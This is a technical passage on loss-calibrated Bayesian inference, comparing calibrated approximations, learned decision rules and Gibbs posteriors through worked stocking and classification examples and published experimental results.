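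The simplest case is estimating a mean under squared error. If the exact posterior has mean $m$ and $q_0=N(m_0,\sigma_0^2)$, the acceptable actions lie within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $m$, and moving the mean of $q_0$ to $a$ costs $(a-m_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2$. So the repair radius is

$$\frac{\big(|m_0-m|-\sqrt\varepsilon\,\big)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}\qquad\text{if }|m_0-m|>\sqrt\varepsilon .$$

Let $m=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, so any estimate between 2 and 4 is adequate. From $q_0=N(0,1)$, the smallest repair moves the mean to 2 and requires a KL divergence of $2^2/2=2$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the variance of $q_0$ is only 0.19, as in the earlier mean-field example, the same repair requires 10.5 nats, because the narrower distribution gives almost no probability to values near 2. The approximation $N(2.5,1)$ is already adequate, and its failure radius is $(1-0.5)^2/2=0.125$ nats.

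A smaller overall KL divergence doesn't imply a better decision. Plummer takes four parameters in two correlated pairs, with correlations 0.70 and 0.35, and compares an approximation that keeps only the first correlation with one that keeps only the second. The first has the smaller divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, 0.07 compared with 0.62, but it does worse when the task is to estimate the variance of the normalized sum of the second pair. It gives 1.00, while the exact posterior gives 1.35, so its regret under squared error is $0.35^2=0.12$. The second approximation has no regret on this task.

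A restricted family can also rule out a good action. If the best action depends only on the correlation between two parameters, a mean-field Gaussian centred at zero can't represent it. If the action also depends on a variance, changing the variance can compensate, but this takes more information, twice as much in one of Plummer's examples. The results about restricted families are local approximations for smooth problems, and they assume the analyst knows quantities that depend on the exact posterior. For now they are more useful for comparing families than for fitting one.

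For pinball loss at level $\tau$, the cost of reaching a stock $a$ is

$$\tau\log\frac{\tau}{F_0(a)}+(1-\tau)\log\frac{1-\tau}{1-F_0(a)},$$

where $F_0(a)$ is the probability of demand below $a$ under the current forecast. Starting from the shop's limiting forecast $N(0,1)$, it would take 0.65 nats to make the right stock of 3.84 optimal. But the theory defines adequacy by regret under the exact posterior, and the shop already uses the exact posterior. Its repair radius is therefore zero at every tolerance, although its regret under real demand is 0.265.

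## Measured gains from loss calibration, and from correcting the decision rule instead

Loss-calibrated expectation propagation reversed the wrong decision in the reactor problem, but that problem was designed to show such a reversal. To judge what loss calibration achieves elsewhere, we need to know whether the model in each experiment was correct. With a correct model, all the regret comes from approximation error, which loss calibration targets, but a gain under a misspecified model may have another cause.

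### Tests in which the model is right

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their algorithm on Gaussian process classification with simulated data. For each of 100 data sets, they drew a random function from the prior, picked 15 input points and generated a positive or negative label at each point from the model's own likelihood, so the model is correct by construction. They set the loss for missing a positive at 1 and varied the loss for a false positive from 1 down to 0.05, which lowers the probability above which "positive" is the better prediction from 0.5 to 0.05.

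The baseline was the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak and matching its curvature there. The calibrated algorithm fits the same kind of Gaussian to the utility-weighted posterior, so the comparison isolates the effect of calibration. The experiment also included ordinary expectation propagation, without calibration. The score is the regret under the exact posterior, estimated with MCMC, divided by the regret of a classifier that always makes the opposite of the best decision.

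| Decision threshold | Laplace | Loss-calibrated Laplace | Expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3875 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 0.275 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1625 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

At a threshold of 0.1625, regret was 15% lower with calibration than with the plain Laplace approximation, and 89% lower with expectation propagation. The table covers test inputs from the same range as the training inputs, but Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also shifted the test range by two different amounts. Over all 15 combinations of loss and shift, calibration beat plain Laplace nine times, tied twice and lost four times, and its largest gain was 26%. Expectation propagation had the lowest regret in 14 of them.

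The last row of the table is odd, because calibration should matter most when the losses are most unequal. A likely reason is the constant $M$, which is set to the maximum loss, here 1. With a threshold of 0.05, the classifier predicts "positive" almost everywhere, and its average loss can hardly exceed 0.05 whatever the true function is. The utility $M-L$ then stays between about 0.95 and 1, so weighting by it barely changes the posterior.

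Expectation propagation, a generic approximation, beat the calibrated method, which weakens the case for loss calibration. The calibrated method changes the target but still fits it with a Gaussian at the peak, and most of the regret apparently came from that fit. Expectation propagation fits better without using the loss, so the same approximation can serve all five losses. A calibrated method should therefore have to beat both its own uncalibrated version and the best generic approximation available for the same computing time. The result may not carry over to large models, because these problems had only one input dimension and 15 data points. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also note that expectation propagation was already known to be especially good at Gaussian process classification.

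Morais and Pillow reran the design with 20 simulated data sets per condition and applied loss calibration to expectation propagation itself. The model was again correctly specified. With a threshold of 0.2 and no shift, the normalized regret was 0.0565 for variational inference with or without calibration, 0.00010 for expectation propagation and 0.00006 for its calibrated version. Calibration therefore reduced the regret of expectation propagation by 40%, but that regret was already very small. When the utilities were most unequal, the calibrated version did slightly worse than the ordinary one for all three test ranges. None of the differences between a method and its calibrated version was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ordinary variational inference had between 60 and 1,800 times the regret of ordinary expectation propagation. Morais and Pillow describe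 the gains from calibration, in their own work and in earlier studies, as "situational, modest".

### Small gains on real data

With real data, nobody knows whether the model is right. In *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested calibration on the standard eight-schools model, which combines noisy estimates of a treatment effect from eight schools. They used a mean-field approximation and a pinball loss that penalizes overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. Calibration lowered the average loss by about 1%, but they measured this on the same eight observations they had fitted, so it is weak evidence of a gain on new data. Calibration moved the approximation towards a region where the exact posterior has more mass, but it also made the marginal distributions slightly narrower, and mean-field approximations already tend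 to be too narrow.

Their larger test used play counts from the music service Last.fm for 1,000 users and 100 artists. The model predicts the logarithm of each count from 20 hidden traits of the user and the artist, plus normal noise. They fitted the model to half of the entries and predicted the other half. Calibration lowered the average loss by 1 to 4% for squared error and for pinball losses at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but standard variational inference was roughly ten times faster. Setting $M$ anywhere from the 50th to the 95th percentile of the observed losses worked well, and the 70th worked best. But they fixed the noise scales at 10 by hand and didn't check how well the model fits the play counts, so some of the gain may come from offsetting a wrong model.

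These percentages refer to the total expected loss, most of which is usually unavoidable. In the example from Plummer with two correlated pairs of parameters, a mean-field approximation has a regret of 0.49 on the first pair and 0.12 on the second. But the squared sum to be guessed varies so much that even the best guesses have expected losses of 5.78 and 3.65. Removing all the regret would lower the expected loss by only 8% for the first pair and 3% for the second.

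A gain of 1 to 4% on Last.fm could therefore be most of the possible improvement or a small part of it. We would need to know how well the exact posterior does on the same entries to tell which.

### Neural networks trained on wrong labels

Cobb and colleagues tested loss calibration by training small networks on 2,500 images of handwritten digits, with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones, and testing them on 10,000 correctly labelled images. A correct answer had a utility of 1, a wrong answer of 3 or 8 had 0.3, and any other wrong answer had 0. The likelihood doesn't account for mislabelling, so the model is misspecified for the correct labels used in the test.

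With clean labels, the standard network, the calibrated network and a network that gave extra weight to 3s and 8s in training all did about equally well. With half the labels corrupted, the calibrated network had the highest utility and the weighted one the lowest. The differences were smaller at 25% and 10% corruption. In a simulated diagnosis problem with some misdiagnosed patients in the training data, the calibrated network again did best and the weighted one did worst. Cobb and colleagues attribute the failure of weighting to overfitting, since it makes the network fit wrong labels in the important classes more closely.

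The calibrated network's advantage may have little to do with unequal utilities. If the utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the utility term for image $x_i$ with chosen label $h_i$ reduces to $\log p(y_i=h_i\mid x_i,\theta)$, the log-likelihood the image would have if the network's choice were its recorded label. When the recorded label is wrong but the network has learned enough from other images to choose the right one, this extra term counteracts the error. Training on a model's own predictions in this way can protect against label noise under any utility. The experiment doesn't include a run with equal utilities, which would separate this effect from calibration to the decision.

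Their largest test used CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and required the network to assign one of 12 classes to every pixel. The utility function penalises false alarms for cars, pedestrians and cyclists only lightly.

| Network | Utility when choosing the most likely class | Utility when choosing the class with the highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 |
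| Weighted classes | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 |

Applying the utility function at the final step raised the standard network's score by 0.057. Calibrating the training as well added another 0.009, or 1.3%, and class weights alone achieved two thirds of that extra gain. The reported scores have no error bars, so we can't tell whether the 0.003 difference between the weighted and calibrated networks would remain after retraining.

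### Learning the decision rule from outcomes

If most of the benefit comes from the final step, it makes sense to work on that step directly. In *Correcting Predictions*, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues leave the approximate posterior as it is and train a small neural network to turn its forecasts into actions. The network receives 20 quantiles of the forecast for each case and returns one number, the action. Let $F_i$ be the forecast for case $i$, $y_i$ the observed outcome and $f_\omega$ the network with weights $\omega$. Training minimizes

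$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\omega(F_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\big(f_\omega(F_i)-\mu_i\big)^2}{s_i^2}.$$

The first term is the average loss on observed outcomes. The second penalizes departures from $\mu_i$, the Bayes action under the approximate posterior. In the simple version, every $s_i$ is 1. The other version refits the model to five resampled data sets and takes $\mu_i$ from the average of the resulting actions and $s_i$ from their spread, which weakens the penalty where the Bayes action is unstable. Changing the loss requires a new network, but the posterior can be reused.

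The shop from the stocking example could use this method. Its forecast settles at $N(0,1)$ and hardly changes from day to day, so the network can only learn a single stock level. Without the penalty, it learns the level that minimizes the pinball loss on past days, which is the 0.9 quantile of past demand. With enough days, this is 3.84, the correct order. After 100 days, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, but the resulting regret averages about 0.008, compared with 0.265 for the Bayes action. The method does not reveal to the shop that its forecast variance is wrong, and the shop now orders the 99.994% quantile of that forecast.

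The penalty pulls the stock back towards the model's choice of 1.28. If we add $\frac{\kappa}{2}(a-1.28)^2$ to the shop's average loss, $\kappa=0.1$ gives a stock of 2.40 and a regret of 0.07, while $\kappa=1$ gives a stock of 1.49 and a regret of 0.22. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues intend this effect because they want the network to correct errors from the approximation, not the model's own mistakes, and they check this on a deliberately wrong linear model.

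On the Last.fm data, with the same model and approximation as in the calibration study, the learned rule lowered the average pinball loss by 7 to 24%, depending on the quantile level. It gave no improvement for squared error, where the network overfitted without the penalty and reproduced the Bayes action when the penalty was strong.

They also tried a much simpler correction that keeps the usual rule but changes the reported quantile. This would be enough for the shop, and Cao's adjustment of predicted quantiles for bicycle rentals works similarly. The correction didn't help on Last.fm. Moving the quantile can repair a forecast that is always too narrow or always too low, so the errors on Last.fm probably differ from one entry to the next.

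Approximation error may not explain the whole gain, because the network learns from real outcomes. At level 0.5, where the best action is the median, the network cut the loss from 0.46 to between 0.41 and 0.42, about 10%, while the forecasts of the mean didn't improve. The model's normal noise puts the mean and the median close together. If the play counts are skewed, the true median differs from the model's, and a network trained on outcomes can estimate it even though the exact posterior would give the wrong median. The pattern could also arise because squared error is sensitive to a few large deviations, which makes it difficult to train with.

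Two other tests show the effect of approximation error more clearly, because they keep the model fixed and vary the quality of the approximation. In a test on household radon levels in Minnesota, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues stopped variational inference early. After 1,000 iterations, when the approximation was still poor, the learned rule had a clearly lower loss than the Bayes action. By about 10,000 iterations, variational inference had reached the loss of an accurate MCMC run, and the rule with the resampling penalty matched it. The rule without a penalty never reached that loss. In a sparse regression on measurements of corn, three of ten runs of variational inference failed to converge and led to very bad predictions. In those three runs, the learned rule recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

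### Correcting forecasts without outcomes

*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, by Vadera, Ghosh, Ng and Marlin, also leaves the posterior alone, but the correction uses no outcomes. It needs only a set of unlabelled inputs and the approximate forecast $\hat p(y\mid x)$ at each one. A second network produces a corrected forecast $q(y\mid x)$, and training maximizes the sum over inputs of

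$$-\frac1M\,\mathbb E_q[\ell(c,y)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\|\,\hat p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $c$ is the best action under the current $q$. This is the linearized version of loss calibration, applied to the forecast instead of the parameters. It makes decisions fast, because a single pass through the second network replaces an average over many posterior samples.

Their simplest test has two normally distributed classes, with 90 negative and 10 positive training cases. The loss is 1 for a missed positive and 0.1 for a false alarm. The network family contains the true class probabilities, so the model is correctly specified. Over ten data sets, the correction lowered the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference, from 0.018 to 0.017 for a Monte Carlo sampler and from 0.021 to 0.018 for a Laplace approximation. The standard deviations across data sets were between 0.007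 and 0.011.

Improvements were larger on the harder tests. Vadera and colleagues let a classifier for randomly rotated photographs refer difficult cases to an expert at a fixed cost. The corrected forecasts led to lower total costs than both ordinary sampling and a loss-calibrated sampler at every referral cost they tried. They also corrupted 30 to 70% of the training labels. The correction was about as good as the calibrated sampler at low levels of corruption and better at moderate ones, but every method did badly at the highest levels. On the CamVid dataset, the correction identified cars, pedestrians and cyclists better than the calibrated methods did.

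It is hard to see how the loss could be responsible for these results. If $q$ could take any value at each input, the maximum for a given action would be

$$q(y\mid x)\propto\hat p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\ell(c,y)/M}.$$

In the two-class test with $M=1$, the best prediction for a case with a 10% chance of being positive is "positive", since the threshold is about 9%. The formula multiplies the probability of a negative by $e^{-0.1}=0.905$, which raises the chance of a positive to 10.9% and leaves the decision unchanged. The same happens at every other probability and in the referral problem, so a perfectly flexible correction that starts from the original forecast would never change a decision in either test.

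The benefit must therefore come either from the inputs themselves or from training one network on many of them, which smooths the forecasts. For the photographs, the correction used ten rotated copies of every training image. Accuracy improved as well as the chosen loss, which suggests that the forecasts got better in general.

Another way to keep the approximate posterior is to correct the expected losses computed from it. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits $q(\theta)$ by maximizing the ordinary ELBO, draws parameters from it and weights each draw in proportion to $p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)/q(\theta)$. This is importance sampling, and with enough draws the weighted averages approach those of the exact posterior. But some draws have to land in the region that affects the decision. For the power plant, $N(0,1)$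 produces a temperature above 6 about once in a billion draws, so an operator who takes a few thousand draws would still keep the plant running.

Whichever correction a decision-maker uses, the expected losses it produces also need to be accurate. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) formalizes this requirement as decision calibration, which means that the estimated losses are accurate for every loss function and every decision rule in a chosen class. Computing the exact posterior doesn't guarantee decision calibration, as the shop's underestimate of its expected loss shows.

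### When calibrated inference is still worth using

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues justify their learned rule partly by observing that the gains from calibrated inference are "typically meagre". The reported gains are consistent with this, including their own 1 to 4% on Last.fm. The average utility gain on CamVid was also small, at 1.3%, but it hid larger improvements in some classes. Intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true areas of a class coincide on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 0.39 for cars and from 0.06 to 0.13 for pedestrians. Few pixels belong to pedestrians, and Cobb and colleagues gave a correct pedestrian pixel the same utility as a correct pixel of sky. If finding pedestrians matters more than that, the utility function should give their pixels more weight, and the measured gain might then be larger.

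Calibrated inference won only one direct comparison, on squared error for Last.fm. It changes the whole approximate posterior, so it can use the model's structure to improve a forecast of the mean, while the learned rule had only the forecasts and some noisy outcomes. That advantage should grow as outcomes become scarcer. The shop sees demand every day, but the plant's operator has no record of past meltdowns on which to train a rule. For such a decision, the realistic alternatives are a calibrated approximation and a better generic one, and in the simulations with a correct model, the better generic approximation reduced regret far more.

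## Why loss calibration does not correct a wrong likelihood

The shop in the stocking example has no approximation error to remove. It already uses the exact posterior, and it still orders 1.28 when it should order 3.84. A better generic approximation can't help it. There is a short argument that loss calibration can't either, at least once the shop has plenty of data:

1. The factor that calibrates the posterior contains no data, so it acts like a change of prior.
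2. The effect of a prior fades as data accumulate.
3. The calibrated posterior therefore ends where the ordinary one does, which under a wrong model is normally the KL-closest parameter.

This holds for the original form of the method. In some widely used implementations, the second step fails, and so the third does too, but this doesn't help the shop.

### Calibration as a change of prior

For a fixed action $a$, loss calibration approximates the posterior weighted by the utility of $a$. If we write out the posterior and regroup, we get

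$$p(\theta\mid x)\,U(\theta,a)\;\propto\;p(x\mid\theta)\,\big[p(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)\big].$$

The bracketed term takes the place of the prior, and the likelihood is unchanged. Jaiswal and colleagues observe the same about their own version, which uses the loss instead of the utility.

In the shop example, calibration barely changes the log odds of $\theta=0$ against $\theta=1$. The linearized factor is $e^{-L/M}$, where $M=2.31$ is the 90th percentile of the losses that real demand causes at a stock of 1.28. After four days with average demand of zero, the model's expected loss for the shop's stock is about 0.086 lower if $\theta=0$ than if $\theta=1$, so calibration adds $0.086/2.31$, or about 0.037, to the log odds. A single day of real demand adds 0.5 on average, so the total effect of calibration is about 7% of the effect of one day's data.

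The argument requires the utility to be positive at the limit, because a prior that is zero at some parameter value stays zero there however much data arrive. The hot power plant violates this condition if "keep running" has utility zero. The action also depends on the data, because the algorithm picks it from the current fit, so the "prior" keeps changing. This doesn't affect the argument if the utilities of all available actions stay between fixed positive bounds, because a bounded factor can't offset a likelihood ratio that grows exponentially in $n$.

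### What the consistency theorem proves

Jaiswal and colleagues proved the argument for correct models. Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameter. For any fixed action, the loss-calibrated approximation concentrates at $\theta_0$ with probability one as $n\to\infty$. In the same limit, every action the calibrated rule selects is optimal under $\theta_0$. They proved the same two results for ordinary variational inference followed by choosing the Bayes action.

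The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The prior density is bounded, continuous and positive around $\theta_0$.
- The expected loss $L(\theta,a)$ is bounded away from zero, continuous in the action and reasonably smooth in $\theta$, and its average under the approximating distributions is well behaved.
- In large samples, the log-likelihood near $\theta_0$ is approximately quadratic.
- The family $\mathcal Q$ contains distributions that can shrink onto $\theta_0$ at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, centred at the maximum likelihood estimate.
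- The set of actions is closed and bounded, which only the result about actions requires.
- The optimizer finds the global optimum.

The proof rules out every limit other than $\theta_0$. The exact posterior concentrates at $\theta_0$, so the KL divergence from it grows without bound for any sequence of distributions that converges elsewhere. The same is true of the divergence from the weighted posterior, because the weighting changes it only by bounded terms. But $\mathcal Q$ contains a sequence that concentrates at $\theta_0$ and whose divergence from the weighted posterior stays bounded. The minimizer's divergence is no larger than that sequence's, so the minimizer must also concentrate at $\theta_0$.

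A newsvendor example illustrates the theorem. Demand follows an exponential distribution with rate 0.68. A missing unit costs 0.1 and a surplus unit costs between 0.001 and 0.009, so the best stock lies between 3.7 and 6.8. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the median distance between the chosen and the best stock shrinks quickly both with and without calibration. The newsvendor also assumes exponential demand, so the study does not test what happens when the model is wrong.

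Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, add finite-sample bounds. For the same newsvendor problem, if the expected loss is curved at its minimum, their bound on the distance from the best stock level shrinks like $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$ for both methods. The constants differ, but the theory does not establish which is smaller. They write that, unlike distributionally robust optimization, which guards against the worst distribution in some set, their approach is not explicitly robust because it "trusts" the posterior.

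### Extending the result to wrong models

Neither paper proves that the calibrated posterior goes to the KL-closest parameter $\theta^*$ when the model is wrong. This is an inference from the limit theorems for misspecified models, though a short one for a fixed action. Wang and Blei proved that the ordinary variational posterior collapses onto $\theta^*$ for any prior that is continuous and positive near $\theta^*$ and meets a mild tail condition. Calibrated inference with a fixed action is ordinary variational inference with the prior $p(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$, so their theorem applies directly if this prior meets those conditions.

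In the shop example with the linearized factor, the logarithm of the changed prior is $-\theta^2/200-L(\theta,a)/M$ plus a constant, and its second derivative is bounded. The calibrated posterior therefore concentrates at $\theta=0$ for every fixed stock, and the forecast approaches $N(0,1)$. The same concentration has not been proved in general when the action changes with the data, although the argument about bounded factors suggests that this makes no difference.

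In models with hidden variables for each observation, such as the cluster a data point belongs to, the variational approximation can also change the limit. Wang and Blei show that variational inference in these models converges to the parameter closest to the truth under a modified likelihood that includes the effect of approximating the hidden variables. A loss-calibrated version with a single utility factor should converge to the same parameter.

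In the exponential newsvendor problem, the limiting decision can be far from the best one. The KL-closest exponential distribution has the same mean as real demand, whatever the shape of the real distribution. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 2.94, which gives the same mean as an exponential with rate 0.68. With a surplus cost of 0.001, the best stock is 2.91, but the newsvendor's stock would approach 6.8, more than twice the maximum possible demand, with or without this kind of calibration.

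### One utility term per data point

The second step of the argument assumes a single calibrating factor. Morais and Pillow use one alongside $N$ factors for the data, so its share of the total shrinks as $N$ grows. But Cobb and colleagues define the joint utility of all predictions as the product of the individual expected utilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per training input. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also add one utility term per data point in their method for continuous decisions. With $N$ utility terms and $N$ likelihood terms, calibration's share of the total doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

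Multiplying the daily utilities is a strange choice for many problems, including the shop's, where costs add up from day to day. If we averaged the utilities before taking the logarithm, identical days would contribute a single term, and its influence would fade as data accumulated, like that of any prior.

Still, a permanent loss-calibration term could in principle correct a permanent error, depending on what the term is computed from. In the method of Cobb and colleagues, it uses only the network's probabilities and the label the network chooses, not the recorded label. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues likewise note that their term depends only on the current posterior approximation, not on the observed outcome.

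For the shop, we can solve the calibrated problem almost completely. The expected loss of stock $a$ under the model is a function of $a-\theta$ alone, which we can write as $g(a-\theta)$. Every day has the same forecast and therefore the same stock, so the linearized objective is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)-\frac nM\,\mathbb E_q[g(a-\theta)].$$

Let $q=N(m,s^2)$. If we move $m$ and $a$ by the same amount, the second term doesn't change, because it depends only on $a-\theta$. So the ELBO alone determines the centre of $q$, which stays at the exact posterior mean. For the best stock, $a=m+1.28\sqrt{1+s^2}$, the second term equals $-\frac nM\,0.1755\sqrt{1+s^2}$. This is higher for smaller $s$, so calibration makes $q$ narrower. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

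$$\frac1{s^2}=n+0.01+\frac{0.1755\,n}{M\sqrt{1+s^2}} .$$

| Calibration | Variance of $q$, 4 days | Stock, 4 days | Variance of $q$, 100 days | Stock, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.249 | 1.432 | 0.0100 | 1.288 |
| $M=2.31$ | 0.233 | 1.423 | 0.0093 | 1.287 |
| $M=0.23$ | 0.146 | 1.372 | 0.0057 | 1.285 |
| Limit as $M\to0$ | 0 | 1.282 | 0 | 1.282 |

The table's figures are based on an average demand of zero. The right order is 3.84, which is more than the uncalibrated stock. Calibration lowers the stock very slightly, and no value of $M$ raises it above the uncalibrated level.

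The limit stays at $\theta=0$ only because of a symmetry in this model, in which the best achievable expected loss is 0.1755 at every $\theta$. In general, with one term per data point, the calibrated posterior concentrates on the parameter that maximizes

$$-\mathrm{KL}(g_0\,\|\,p_\theta)+\max_a\log U(\theta,a),$$

where $g_0$ is the distribution of the data. The added term is larger for parameters under which the model expects its own best action to do well. So the third step of the argument fails here, since the limit need not be the KL-closest parameter.

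It can even spoil a correct model. Suppose the shop models demand as $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and learns $\sigma$. The ordinary posterior then concentrates on the true value of 3, and the shop orders the right 3.84. The model's best expected loss is now $0.1755\,\sigma$, so calibration favours small values of $\sigma$. With $M$ at the 90th percentile of the losses, which is now 0.89, the limit solves

$$9=\sigma^2+\frac{0.1755}{0.89}\,\sigma^3,$$

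which gives $\sigma=2.46$ and a stock of 3.15. The regret is about 0.015, and more data won't reduce it. This doesn't contradict the consistency theorem, which covers a single factor.

### Help by luck, and help by tuning

A change that ignores the outcomes can still bring the result closer to the truth. After four days, calibration with $M=2.31$ lowers the shop's stock by about 0.01. This is an improvement if the stock was above 3.84, which requires average demand above 2.42 on those days. Four-day averages have a standard deviation of 1.5, so average demand is that high in about 5% of samples.

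Calibration can also bring a lasting improvement by luck. If the model still learns $\sigma$ but real demand follows a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation of 3, the right stock is 3.41. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The ordinary posterior still leads to a stock of 3.84, and the calibrated one leads to about 3.15. Calibration lowers regret from 0.004 to 0.002 because the model's error happens to lead to too much stock, and calibration reduces the stock.

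Label noise may be an example. In Cobb and colleagues' digit experiment, reinforcing the network's own choices could help because the wrong labels were random. If most images of a 3 had been labeled 8, the network would have learned to classify 3s as 8s, and the utility term would have reinforced the mistake.

For squared error, it is easy to see what the term does when it helps. Let $\mu_i(\theta)$ be the model's mean prediction for case $i$. The best action is the average of $\mu_i$ under $q$, and the linearized term becomes

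$$-\frac1M\big[\mathrm{Var}_q(\mu_i)+\text{noise variance}\big].$$

When the noise is fixed, as in the Last.fm model, calibration only penalizes uncertainty about the mean prediction $\mu_i$. In that model, $\mu_i$ is a sum of products of uncertain traits, so penalizing its variance can also change its mean. This could explain part of the small gain under squared error, since almost any regularizer can improve results on held-out data.

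Outcomes can, however, enter through the tuning of $M$. They do so to a small extent in the recipe of Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, who set $M$ to a quantile of the losses on the training data. That quantile is a single number that controls the strength of calibration but not its direction. An analyst could also try many values of $M$ and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out outcomes. With Laplace demand and enough data, this search would give $M\approx1.74$, for which the stock is 3.41 and the regret is zero.

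That improvement comes from the held-out outcomes, which were used to choose $M$, the calibration parameter that changes the stock. Adjusting the quantile level directly would have given the same stock with much less computation, and it could also have raised the stock when needed. Tuning $M$ can only lower the stock here, so it can't help a shop that orders too little. In the original example, where the model's variance is fixed at 1 and average demand is near zero, the best $M$ is infinite, which switches calibration off.

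### A learned rule that overrode its model

If outcomes can correct a wrong model, a decision rule trained on outcomes should be able to correct it. *Correcting Predictions* (Kuśmierczyk et al.) tests this by fitting a straight line, a model known to be wrong, to strongly curved data with one covariate, using a loss whose best action is an upper quantile. The fit had no approximation error, so the Bayes action was already the best decision the model could support, and it was also a straight line.

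The decision network received only quantiles of the forecast, not the covariate. Without a penalty, it still produced a curve that followed the upper quantile of the data. It could do so because a sloping line gives each value of the covariate its own forecast. If the median forecast is $0.5+2x$, for instance, a median of 1.5 means that $x=0.5$. The network can therefore recover the covariate from the forecast and learn the curve directly, using the linear model for little more than identifying the input. If the line were nearly flat, the covariate would be much harder to recover.

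They then added the penalty for departing from the Bayes action. As they increased its weight, the decisions moved smoothly from the curve back towards the straight line. A strong enough penalty stopped the network from overriding the model.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues regard the override as a fault because users need to rely on their interpretation of the model. Someone who reads the slope of the line as the effect of the covariate would be misled if the decisions came from a curve that is not in the model. If the decisions are good, people may also fail to notice that the model is bad, and so never fix it.

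But the penalty grows with distance from the Bayes action under the approximate posterior, whether an error in the model or an error in the approximation caused that distance. This is a problem for their suggestion to choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation. When the model is wrong, overriding it lowers the held-out loss, so cross-validation should favour a weak penalty that lets the network do so. An analyst who wants decisions that stay faithful to the model has to set the penalty's strength another way, for example by checking how far the rule departs from an accurate MCMC run.

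A decision-maker judged only on losses would usually want the override. The shop sees demand every day, faces the same costs each day, and uses $\theta$ only to place orders. It should train the rule without a penalty once it has enough data to avoid overfitting. The case for the override is weaker if conditions are about to change. If the shop plans to double its price, a model of how demand responds to price at least offers a forecast, while the shop has no outcomes at the new price with which to train the rule.

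## Replacing the likelihood with a loss: Gibbs posteriors

A Gibbs posterior uses the losses from real outcomes, as the learned decision rule does, but builds them into the posterior. The analyst keeps a prior and a range of plausible values but no longer needs a likelihood.

### The loss in place of the log-likelihood

Let $\ell(\theta,x_i)$ be the loss of $\theta$ on observation $x_i$, and let $L_n(\theta)=\sum_i\ell(\theta,x_i)$ be the total. Here $\theta$ doesn't have to index a probability model. It can be a median, a classification rule or a stock level. The Gibbs posterior with learning rate $\eta>0$ is

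$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(\theta)\,e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p(\theta)\,e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}\,d\theta ,$$

provided that $Z$ is positive and finite.

The same distribution solves an optimization problem. Suppose we want a distribution $q$ with a low average loss on the data that also stays close to the prior. Adding the two costs and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

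$$\eta\,\mathbb E_q[L_n(\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)\,e^{-\eta L_n(\theta)}}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\eta)-\log Z .$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, the minimizer is $q=\pi_\eta$. *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining* (Jiang and Tanner, 2008) credits this result to Zhang's 2006 work.

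If the loss is $-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, the Gibbs posterior is the exact Bayesian posterior, and the quantity to minimize is the negative ELBO. With another loss, the posterior normally concentrates on the parameter with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution, rather than on the KL-closest parameter.

### The argument from coherence

A formula that resembles Bayes' rule doesn't automatically deserve the same trust. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that it is the only rational way to update beliefs through a loss. Their argument has five premises:

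1. The quantity of interest is the $\theta$ that minimizes the expected loss under the true distribution. It exists even if every model is wrong, so people can have prior beliefs about it.
2. A valid update exists, and it depends only on the prior and on the loss of each $\theta$ on the data.
3. Reporting a posterior is a decision. Its cost is the sum of a misfit to the data and a distance from the prior, because the data and the prior are separate pieces of information.
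4. The misfit of a distribution $q$ is its expected loss, $\mathbb E_q[\ell(\theta,x)]$.
5. Updating on one batch of data and then on another gives the same posterior as updating on both at once.

The last premise determines which divergence measures distance from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, among divergences that average a convex function of the density ratio, only KL divergence satisfies this premise, up to a scale factor. The Gibbs posterior then follows from the calculation above.

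With a divergence other than KL, the posterior can depend on whether the data are processed in one batch or several. Suppose $\theta$ is either A or B, with prior probability 0.5 each, and A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1 on each of two observations. With KL divergence and $\eta=1$, updating on one observation at a time raises the probability of A to 0.73 and then to 0.88, and a single update on both also gives 0.88. With half the chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac12\mathbb E_p[(q/p-1)^2]$, in place of KL, the probability of A rises to 0.75 and then to 0.94, but a single update on both observations gives 1.

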